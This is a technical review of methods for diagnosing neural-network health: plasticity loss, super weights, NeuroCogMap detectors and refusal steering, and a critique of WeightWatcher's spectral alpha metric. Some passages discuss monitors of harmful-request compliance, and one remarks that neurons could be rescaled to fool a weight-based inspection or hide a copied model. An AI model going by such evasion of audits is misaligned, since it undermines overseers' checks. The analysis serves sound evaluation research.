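Effective rank can also reveal duplicate neurons, which a count of inactive neurons would miss. Suppose the columns for four neurons are equally long and at right angles to each other, so the effective rank is 4. If the fourth neuron becomes a copy of the third, the singular values become proportional to 1, 1, √2 and 0. The effective rank falls to about 3.0, although all four neurons are still active.

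*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) tracked these changes in four kinds of network, including vision transformers. As training accuracy fell, dead or duplicate units became more common, depending on the architecture, and activations became less varied.

### Resetting inactive units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, measures how active each unit is and periodically gives the least active ones new starting weights. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), methods that stop units from dying can greatly reduce the loss of plasticity. In the paper's experiments, a network learned a long series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels rearranged differently. As the network lost plasticity, its share of dead units rose and its effective rank fell.

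The paper infers that dead units are one cause of the loss. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a reset can change more than whether a unit is active. New starting weights are usually small and random, so they may also reduce the average size of the weights and raise the effective rank. Making one of these changes at a time would help show which matters.

### Plasticity in language models

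Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether language models lose plasticity too. They trained eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings:

1. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, followed by the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian.
2. They trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.
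3. They repeated the cycle with new text in the same eight languages.

At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but after enough cycles it slowed their learning. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million did so only after the seventh. The changes were small. In the largest model, the average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by a little over 1.5% before it began to rise.

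The researchers fitted a formula for the number of tasks T, each with 5 billion tokens, after which a model with P parameters starts to lose plasticity:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

By this formula, doubling the number of parameters delays the loss by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula puts the loss at 4 or 5 tasks for the smallest model, about 138 for the largest, and 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters. The last figure roughly agrees with an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, which found that models of that size did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had exceeded 2 trillion tokens. But the formula fits two of the eight models poorly, and applying it to models far larger than any of the eight is speculative.

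Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language are not necessary for the loss. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens on the mixture, instead of 320 billion, to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test.

### Warning signs that don't track the loss

Researchers had linked growing weights and inactive units to plasticity loss in other networks, but neither was a reliable predictor here. Nor were two changes in the attention heads:

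| Sign | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Growing weights | In the 53-million-parameter model, average weight size rose while learning improved. In the 106-million-parameter model, it fell for 12 cycles after learning had started to get worse. |
| Inactive units | In the 12-million-parameter model, their share did not rise after the fifth cycle, but learning kept getting worse. |
| Heads that attend to very few positions | They became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and less common in the 106-million-parameter one. |
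| Heads that spread attention almost evenly | They became more common before the loss in the 106-million-parameter model, but after it in the 12-million-parameter one. |

Some changes were still extreme. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of units were inactive. The researchers counted a unit as inactive if its average absolute activation was at most 1% of the layer's average.

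Such a relative measure can mislead. Suppose a layer has 100 units with an average activation of 1, and one of them rises to 10,000. The layer's average is now about 101, so the other 99 units count as inactive although they haven't changed. An analyst who finds many inactive units should also look at their actual activations.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that they have not found a "smoking gun", and they tested no remedies. A more reliable way to find out whether a language model can still learn is to train a copy on new data and compare its progress with that of an earlier checkpoint.

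### Super weights

A network can also be fragile because it depends on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that removing one weight can ruin a model.

Yu and colleagues searched for these super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, because a weight's size alone is not a reliable guide. A weight contributes its value multiplied by the activation it receives. A weight of 2 that receives an activation of 500 contributes 1,000, while a weight of 5 that receives 0.1 contributes 0.5.

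*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that the super weights in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, are critical. But in two models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no effect on any of three measures. The paper also notes that the original evidence came mainly from Llama and OLMo models, so other language models may not have a super weight that analysts can find this way.

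Random damage would rarely reveal such a weakness. If one weight in 7 billion is critical, removing a million weights at random has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including it. Tests of one function can miss it too. The group of neurons that promotes vowels after "an" can lose any one member with little effect, but this redundancy doesn't protect the rest of the network.

### A map of 270 groups

Researchers have also looked for signs of failure in groups of components. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse-autoencoder features and compared their activity in good and bad answers. They studied Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, and did most of the analysis on Gemma2-2B. They built the map as follows:

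1. They collected 5,683 papers on language models and drew up a list of 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, with datasets that test them.
2. They ran the model on questions and answers from these datasets and recorded each feature's average activation in each sentence of the answers.
3. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 3% of the sentences, and then the less selective half of those that remained.
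4. They clustered features that responded to the same sentences, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers.
5. They tried 10 to 300 groups in steps of 10. The best number was 270, according to a score that combined the quality of the clustering, the quality of the groups' written descriptions and how little the descriptions overlapped.

Sun and colleagues call the groups parcels, a term from brain mapping. Changing the settings for simplifying the data before clustering altered the groups somewhat, with an average Jaccard index of 0.73 between the closest matches. They used the same random seed throughout, so this comparison doesn't show how much the groups depend on the seed. They also discarded rarely active features, so the map could miss the cause of a rare failure.

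To link groups to capabilities, the researchers measured how active each group was on the relevant datasets and how adding or subtracting its features changed the probability of the correct answer. These two measurements make up half of the final score. The other half is the similarity between the written descriptions of the group and the capability, so a misleading description can create a misleading link.

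Suppressing the linked groups did more harm than suppressing unrelated ones. In Llama, suppressing the top-ranked groups left the correct tokens with about 34% of their original probability on average, compared with 84% for unrelated groups. Some difference was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the links partly for such effects.

### Two patterns behind false answers

Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on NQ-Open, which has 3,610 plain factual questions.

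On TruthfulQA, a group named "Binary Fact-Check" was more active in true answers, while "Country Identification" and "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" were more active in false ones. The researchers conclude that the model recalled associated facts without checking them enough.

On NQ-Open, "Country Identification" was more active in true answers. In false answers, several groups involved in recalling facts were still active, but their activity was less closely correlated from one token to the next. The researchers interpret this as a failure to coordinate the recall of facts.

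Activity in the "Country Identification" group differed by about 39 units in both comparisons, but in opposite directions, so a monitor that treated high activity in this group as a sign of error would help on TruthfulQA and do harm on NQ-Open.

The explanations are less certain than the difference between the patterns, because the researchers measured activity while the model was processing the answer. A false answer that names a country could activate "Country Identification" simply because it contains the name. True answers to misconception questions are often denials, which could activate a fact-checking group even if the model had not checked anything.

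### Names written by another model

These explanations depend heavily on the groups' names. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, generated each group's name and description from keywords, a summary of the datasets that activated the group, and up to 50 examples with high activation.

Three people with computer-science training checked 60 of the descriptions. By majority vote, they passed 52, partly passed 4 and failed 2, and they reached no majority on the other 2. They checked the descriptions against examples with high activation, the same kind of evidence that the language model had used to write them. Their approval therefore shows that the descriptions fit the examples, but it doesn't show that a group called "Binary Fact-Check" checks facts.

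A stricter test used the descriptions to predict how active each group would be on new datasets. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.21 in Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.27 in Llama, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative methods. The descriptions therefore contain some information, but these correlations would account for only about 4% and 7% of the variation in a linear prediction.

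The researchers also increased each group's activity and checked whether the model's answers became more similar to the group's description. They used the best result from several strengths and left out answers that did not change, so this test favours the descriptions. A better test of "Binary Fact-Check" would pair true claims with false ones in nearly identical wording and measure whether suppressing the group makes the model worse at telling them apart.

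### Detection scores and their baselines

Sun and colleagues then used the differences between good and bad answers to build detectors. Each detector reduces the activity of the groups and capabilities, and the correlations between them, to 12 numbers. It combines these using weights learned from labelled answers.

The detectors were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For false answers, the mean over six datasets was 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT, so the detector misranked about one pair in three in the smaller model and one in six in the larger. For refusal failures, where the model complies with a harmful request, the means were 0.992 and 0.990.

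The score of 0.99 is less impressive than it seems because the detector reads the completed answer, and a refusal usually looks very different from harmful instructions. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help" might also score well.

The baselines for refusal were weak as well. One measured how unlikely the text was, another used the model's first few token probabilities, and a third altered the prompt slightly to see whether the response changed. In Llama, the last two scored between 0.49 and 0.57, close to guessing. The researchers did not include an ordinary probe trained on the model's activations in this comparison. Where they did include one, the advantage of the groups varied:

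| Task | Model | Groups | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | Gemma2-2B | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Biased answers | Gemma2-9B-IT | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| False answers, NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.691 | 0.632 |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.663 | 0.632 |
| Refusal failures, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.984 | not compared |

For biased answers, the probe did just as well without groups, and the same may be true of refusal. For false answers, the groups did better than the probe. But on NQ-Open, sampling several answers and checking whether they agree scored 0.673, nearly as high as the groups, without using labels or activations.

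Errors in the labels also make the scores for false answers harder to interpret. When people checked 150 of these labels, they agreed exactly with only 61%, and they often disagreed because they considered an answer partly correct. The researchers also trained and tested each detector on answers from the same dataset. Because "Country Identification" changes direction between datasets, a detector trained on one could do much worse on another.

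### Steering

The researchers next tried to prevent failures by changing the groups' activity while the model generated text. For each kind of failure, they chose up to three groups that were underactive in bad answers and three that were overactive. They then added the features of the underactive groups to the residual stream and subtracted those of the overactive ones.

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
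|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests, AdvBench | Gemma2-2B | 38.3% | 98.6% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, JBB-Behaviors | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| Correct answers, NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.9% | 46.1% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Unbiased answers about disability | Gemma2-2B | 56.2% | 88.8% |
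| Unbiased answers about disability | Gemma2-9B-IT | 88.4% | 84.8% |

The smallest model, Gemma2-2B, gained the most. It is a base model, which its developers had not trained to follow instructions, so its low refusal rate probably reflects a lack of training rather than damage to a working safety mechanism. Gemma2-9B-IT had received this training, but where it already refused nearly every harmful request, steering could improve little. These results therefore give little evidence about whether steering can repair a refusal mechanism that has stopped working.

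The refusal rates also come only from harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Sun and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention by its score on the target task, with no penalty for harming other abilities. They don't report refusals on harmless requests or general ability after steering, so it is unknown whether the model still performed normally.

The steering formula may have side effects. For a group such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation", whose activity differed by 105 units between refusals and failures, the formula can add every feature in the group at up to 26% of its highest recorded activation, at every token. A sparse autoencoder normally has only a few features active at a time, so this could produce activations unlike any that occurred in the model's training. An analyst could check for this by running the steered model on ordinary text and measuring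 its KL divergence from the original model. Asking it harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would show whether it now refuses too much.

### Cause or accompaniment

A pattern that appears in nearly every failed refusal may be a cause of the failure or a result of it. "Concrete Action Processing" was more active when the model complied with harmful requests, but a list of instructions describes concrete actions, so the group may be responding to what the model has already written. Correlations between groups also do not establish that one group influences another, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

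Steering provides causal evidence that strongly activating some groups can make Gemma2-2B refuse. It doesn't show that the model had complied because activity in those groups was low.

Several experiments could separate these possibilities. If the groups already differ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, the answer's words can't explain the difference. An analyst could then suppress "Legal-Moral Evaluation" on requests the model normally refuses. If the refusals stop while other abilities survive, the group is necessary for refusing. The analyst could also raise the group's activity, only to its usual level in refusals, on requests where the model normally complies. This would test whether low activity explains those failures. Steering random groups equally hard would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way.

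## Reading structural health from weight spectra

Most of the signs of damage described so far appear only when a network runs on data. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed judging each layer from its weights alone. Their method reduces each layer to one number, alpha, which their open-source tool WeightWatcher calculates. If alpha is reliable, anyone who downloads a model can check its structural health (whether it will keep performing, keep learning and tolerate damage) without training data or test questions.

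### From weights to alpha

The method has three steps:

1. Compute the layer's weight spectrum, the eigenvalues of its weight matrix multiplied by the matrix's own transpose. Each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches its input along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
2. Choose a cutoff and fit a power law to the eigenvalues above it, which form the tail of the spectrum. Under a power law, the density of eigenvalues at size λ is proportional to λ^−α.
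3. Read the exponent α, or alpha.

A small alpha means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest. If alpha is 2, 1 in 10 of the tail eigenvalues is more than ten times the cutoff. The share falls to 1 in 1,000 if alpha is 4, and to 1 in 100,000 if alpha is 6.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, estimate alpha with a standard formula, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail:

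alpha = 1 + n / (sum of ln(eigenvalue / cutoff))

Suppose the cutoff is 1 and the tail contains the eigenvalues 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. Their logarithms are about 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, which add up to 3.99, so alpha is 1 + 4/3.99, or about 2.0.

Alpha depends on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 1.5 leaves only 2, 3 and 6 in the tail and increases alpha to about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues put the largest half of the eigenvalues in the tail. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, uses only the largest tenth. Loftus also found that moving the cutoff between the 70th and 95th percentiles changed the alpha of a typical trained network from 1.47 to 1.87. Some papers also leave out the 1 at the start of the formula, which would change the 2.0 in the example to 1.0. Alpha values are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula and the same rule for the cutoff.

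### The recommended range

Martin and Mahoney call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation. A new layer has random weights, and the eigenvalues of a large random matrix stay within a predictable band. For example, if the weights have a variance of 1 and the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, nearly all eigenvalues lie between 0.25 and 2.25 times the number of rows. Training builds correlations among the weights, which push some eigenvalues out of the band and eventually produce a heavy tail. According to the theory, a heavy tail is a sign that the layer has learned general patterns.

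The usual recommendation is an alpha between 2 and 6. A value above 6 is supposed to mean that the layer is under-trained, and a value below 2 is supposed to mean that it has memorised its training data. The literature doesn't apply these limits consistently. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) gives the healthy range as 2 to 4, so a layer with an alpha of 5 would be under-trained by that standard but healthy by the usual one. Zhang and colleagues reverse the labels, describing layers with larger values as "over-trained".

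Developers have used the range in practice. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters. In its last stage of training, the model learned to prefer the better answer in each pair. The team ran WeightWatcher on checkpoints from this stage to look for over-trained and under-trained layers, and report that the results informed their training adjustments and choice of models.

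The team also relied on ordinary benchmarks, for example to decide how to merge several checkpoints into one model. Their account of the monitoring includes no comparison with decisions made without alpha, so it shows that the tool is practical for a model of this size but not that it improved Bielik.

### Published models and reversed trends

The best-known evidence for the method comes from a 2021 study of published models by Martin, Peng and Mahoney. According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), the study found that several measures of the spectrum, averaged over a network's layers, strongly predicted the quality of image models when the comparison stayed within a group of related models. Some measures combined alpha with the size of the eigenvalues, and others used size alone.

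That condition matters because a trend can reverse when an analyst pools several groups. In this invented example, each family has three models:

| Family | Alpha | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 72%, 71%, 70% |
| B | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 82%, 81%, 80% |

Within each family, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for every unit that alpha rises. But a straight line fitted to all six models shows accuracy rising by 4 points per unit, because family B has both higher alphas and higher accuracy. Its advantage might come from more training data, which is unrelated to alpha. Someone who picked the model with the lowest alpha would get 72% accuracy, while even the worst model in family B scores 80%.

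Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Loftus says that Martin and Mahoney themselves reported a case of it in 2021, among models that differed in data, architecture and training settings at once. Published models usually differ in all these ways, so a correlation across them can't show what alpha indicates about any one model.

### A statistical explanation

Wilson and colleagues, including Mahoney, try to explain why the spectrum should predict quality. They start from the marginal likelihood, an established statistical measure. It is the probability of the training answers given the features a network has learned, averaged over all the weights its final layer might have had. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, so lower free energy is better.

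Calculating the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the final layer's weights are enough to compare two models trained on the same data, because the remaining terms depend only on the dataset and cancel out. One assumption is that the network fits its training data perfectly, which large language models usually do not.

The formula contains a setting that controls how strongly it penalises large weights. At the value of this setting that minimises the free energy,

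free energy = constant + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean)

For the eigenvalues 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the arithmetic mean is 3.125 and the geometric mean is about 2.71, so the second term is 0.07. The term would be zero if all four eigenvalues were equal. With the setting held fixed, Wilson and colleagues derive a best heaviness for the tail, and the free energy gets worse if the tail is heavier or lighter than that.

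They then compared the free energy with test accuracy across published models. The rank correlation was −0.71 for image models trained on ImageNet, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. The Pythia and Qwen3.5 correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because with only six models, a measure unrelated to accuracy would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, about 18% and 10% of the time respectively. The models in each set also differ in size, and parameter count alone might rank them just as well.

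The free energy followed test error much more closely within single training runs, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 for an image classifier trained on two datasets, and 0.99 and 0.97 for Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. But the researchers fixed the penalty setting after training, using the weights from the point where test error was lowest. For the image classifier, recalculating the setting at each step gave poor correlations. The method therefore still needed the test data it was meant to replace. In the Pythia runs, test error mostly fell during training, so almost any quantity that changed steadily would have correlated with it.

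The measure also failed for vision transformers and for image models that use dropout just before the final layer, and WeightWatcher's measures did equally badly. The explanation gives a reason why a spectrum could contain information about quality, but it applies most directly to final layers of networks trained on the same data, and it concerns the free energy rather than alpha.

### Label noise

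Controlled experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing published models, because the researcher can change one thing at a time. Loftus trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after replacing a share of the training labels with random ones. He used 21 noise levels, from 0% to 100%, and three random seeds for each. The test labels were always correct.

He then predicted test accuracy from the alpha of one middle layer. For each noise level, he fitted a line to the other 20 and checked its prediction for the one left out. Alpha accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 14.9% for the best measure based on the overall size of the weights.

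Loftus suggests that correct labels follow a few general patterns, which a layer can store in a few strong directions. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise individual examples, which spreads the changes over many directions. In the network's first layer, 6.4% of eigenvalues left the random band after training on correct labels, compared with 76% after training on shuffled ones.

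This experiment also shows that a layer's alpha can fall within the recommended range of 2 to 6 even when the network fails to generalise. The network trained on shuffled labels had an alpha of 3.5 in its first layer, but its test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing. Its alpha was higher than that of the network trained on correct labels (2.1), although the theory associates memorisation with values below 2.

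Loftus next kept the labels correct and varied the network's width and depth, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, in 180 combinations. Alpha now accounted for only 16.7% of the variation in accuracy, slightly less than the total size of the weights (21.9%). Accuracy varied little in this experiment, from 91.1% to 98.6%, which makes it harder to predict. But the result was also negative on a set of small photographs, where accuracy varied more widely, from 62.7% to 78.8%.

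Alpha is therefore useful for detecting bad labels when everything else stays the same. Loftus calibrated a detector on artificial noise and applied it to human-labelled photographs. The detector estimated a noise level of about 9% with an error of 3%, and one of about 40% with an error of 9%. Using such a detector requires first training several networks with known amounts of noise.

### Privacy leakage

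Preen and Smith tested whether weight spectra can show how much a network reveals about its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. The strongest attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many similar networks for comparison, and Preen and Smith used 64 of them.

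They trained 44 small networks on photographs and another 44 on a table of numerical data, varying the size and training settings. They attacked each network and compared the attack's overall success with measures of the weights:

| Measure | Correlation, photographs | Correlation, table |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Gap between training and test performance | 0.68 | 0.54 |

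Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For eigenvalues of 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, it is 12.5/6, or about 2.1. Stable rank predicted the attack's success better than alpha on the photographs and about as well on the table. Preen and Smith think it mainly reflected the networks' capacity, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank. If so, an auditor could get much of the same information from the width of the layers.

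Alpha did better on a stricter test of leakage, which measures how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1 in 1,000 non-members. When Preen and Smith used alpha to flag the networks that leaked most on this test, its AUROC was 0.75 on the photographs and 0.74 on the table (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Stable rank scored 0.67 and 0.29, so it did worse than guessing on the table. An auditor who chooses a spectral measure for one kind of leak can therefore misjudge another. Preen and Smith regard their results as correlations that may not extend to transformers.

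### Model lineage

Zhang and colleagues used alpha for a different purpose, to identify which base model a language model came from. They calculated alpha for seven types of weight matrix in every layer. To compare two models, they checked whether the same layers had high and low values in both. They tested 128 models derived from eight base models and matched 126 to the right one.

This works because most later training hardly changes the spectrum. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, a further-trained version of it, both had an alpha of about 2.85. In a model they followed from the start of training, the pattern across layers settled after about 16,000 steps.

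The same stability makes alpha less useful for monitoring later training. If an extra round of training weakened a model's refusals, alpha might barely change. The Bielik team applied WeightWatcher at this late stage, when the spectrum probably contained little new information.

Zhang and colleagues also used the alphas to predict benchmark scores for 499 models. For each model, they found the three others with the most similar patterns of alpha and averaged their scores, giving more weight to closer matches. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average error was about 2 points. This accuracy may come partly from matching models derived from the same base, which often have similar scores. Shared origins may not fully explain it, though, because in a further test within two model families, the predicted ranking was still significantly related to the true one in seven of eight cases. Since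 the method only compares patterns and doesn't assume that any particular alpha is healthy, its accuracy is not evidence for the range of 2 to 6.

### Same outputs, different spectrum

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, raise a more fundamental objection. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, so a measure of the weights can differ between them even though they behave the same.

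A layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to show this. The first neuron copies the first input and the second copies the second, so the incoming weights form the identity matrix, and so do the outgoing weights. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For the input (2, 3):

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2 and 3 | 20 and 3 |
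| Outputs | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Spectrum of the incoming weights | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 |

The output for each input stays the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its activation by 10, and the outgoing weight then cancels that factor.

Rescaling also changes alpha in a layer with enough eigenvalues for a fit. Suppose each neuron receives a different input, and the tail eigenvalues are again 1.5, 2, 3 and 6. If we rescale the neuron whose eigenvalue is 6 in the same way, its eigenvalue becomes 600. With the cutoff still at 1, alpha falls from 2.0 to about 1.5. Under the usual rule, we would reclassify the layer from healthy to having memorised its data, although the network gives exactly the same answers.

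Alpha doesn't change if we multiply a whole layer by 10 and divide the next layer by 10. Within each layer, the eigenvalues and the cutoff change by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Measures of size do change, and Mason-Williams and colleagues prove that such a rescaling can make every WeightWatcher measure they list except alpha arbitrarily large or small. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that alpha is unaffected by this kind of rescaling, but rescaling single neurons can still change it.

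### Whether ordinary training avoids the problem

A defender of alpha could plausibly reply that ordinary training would not produce such lopsided weights. Neurons in the same layer usually start with weights of similar size, and many developers use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the two-neuron example, the rescaling raises this sum from 4 to about 102 without improving any answer, so weight decay would push the weights back.

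The reply works only for models whose training is known. Someone who wanted a model to pass an inspection could rescale its neurons after training to change its alphas without affecting its performance. The reply also implies that alpha depends on how the weights were produced as well as on what the network does.

The experiments in the paper don't depend on rescaling single neurons. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks on handwritten digits, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons. Average accuracy was 96.8%, and every layer's average alpha was within the recommended range. They then changed one layer at a time in two ways:

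- **Resetting the layer to its own starting weights.** For the third, fourth and fifth layers, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, although alpha often ended up far outside the range.
- **Replacing the layer with new random weights.** Accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, whichever layer they replaced. The alphas were spread in much the same way as after a reset.

Alpha therefore couldn't distinguish a nearly harmless change from one that ruined the model. The researchers also replaced layers with random weights in two image models and two versions of GPT-2, and found almost no correlation between a layer's alpha and the model's performance. In the vision transformer, many layers had an alpha far outside the range while the model kept most of its accuracy. In the other image model, ResNet34, many layers had an alpha within the range while the model's accuracy was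 close to chance.

These results are compatible with a narrower version of the theory, in which alpha shows whether a layer has learned much but doesn't measure the quality of the network. A layer with its starting weights is untrained, and a high alpha correctly indicates this. The network still works because the other layers can do without what that layer had learned. Even for this purpose, alpha would be unreliable for a single layer, because about 17% of 10,000 untrained layers with 512 inputs and 512 neurons had an alpha between 2 and 6.

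The results for Pythia-1B are also less clear than those for the small networks. Resetting attention matrices lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 47.7% to about 42%, and the resulting alphas averaged between 22 and 29. The loss of more than 5 percentage points in accuracy suggests the model's function had changed noticeably, although Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the accuracy as typically preserved.

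Another experiment answers the defender more directly, because it controls alpha during training. The researchers fixed each layer's spectrum and trained only the directions associated with the eigenvalues. They held alpha at 2 to 6 in one set of networks, 10 to 12 in a second and 18 to 20 in a third. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the sets. All of them did worse than normally trained networks (the third set reached 90.2%), which the researchers attribute to the fixed spectrum. An alpha between 2 and 6 is clearly not necessary for learning, although recognising digits is an easy task and a harder one might still show a difference.

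Mason-Williams and colleagues also suggest why so many good models fall within the range. Networks with the usual starting weights ended up there after training. Networks that started with a higher alpha also learned the task, and their alpha moved towards the range, though some good ones finished outside it. The range may therefore reflect common training methods rather than what a network needs to perform well.

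### Which comparisons are defensible

Alpha is best justified as a way to compare checkpoints from one training run, because the architecture, the starting weights and usually the data are the same, which rules out most other explanations for a difference. Suppose one layer's alpha rises from 3 to 9 between two checkpoints while the other layers stay the same. The analyst should first repeat the calculation with several cutoffs, then check whether the learning rate or weight decay changed at that point, since either could alter the spectrum without damaging anything. If neither the cutoff nor the training settings explain the jump, the analyst can measure the loss on new data to see whether performance has suffered. If the loss has not changed, the analyst can still directly test how well the network learns new data or tolerates damage, since alpha hasn't been shown to predict either.

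A steady fall in alpha is harder to interpret. In the image classifiers that Wilson and colleagues studied, test error was lowest at an intermediate tail heaviness, so a falling alpha could indicate improvement early in training and deterioration later.

Comparing separate runs requires the same architecture and training settings, and a calibration for the property being measured. Otherwise, a difference in width or learning rate could hide the effect or imitate it. Loftus's noise detector meets these requirements. Testing whether one model derives from another requires less control because the test relies only on the similarity between two patterns, although someone could disguise a copied model by rescaling its neurons unevenly.

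Ranking unrelated models by their average alpha is not defensible, because they may differ in data, size and training method, and any of these differences can reverse the trend. The free-energy argument also assumes the same training data. Judging a single downloaded model by whether its layers' alphas fall between 2 and 6 is hardly better, because networks with useless predictions can pass this test and good ones can fail it.

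A better measure may be possible. Mason-Williams and colleagues point to earlier work on sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Critics showed that rescaling could alter sharpness without altering the network's function, and researchers then developed versions that rescaling doesn't affect. For ReLU layers, an analyst could try something similar by scaling each neuron's incoming weight vector to the same length and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate. The two networks in the earlier example would then have the same spectrum. But this would also change the alphas of ordinary networks, so researchers would need new tests to find which values, if any, predict a problem.
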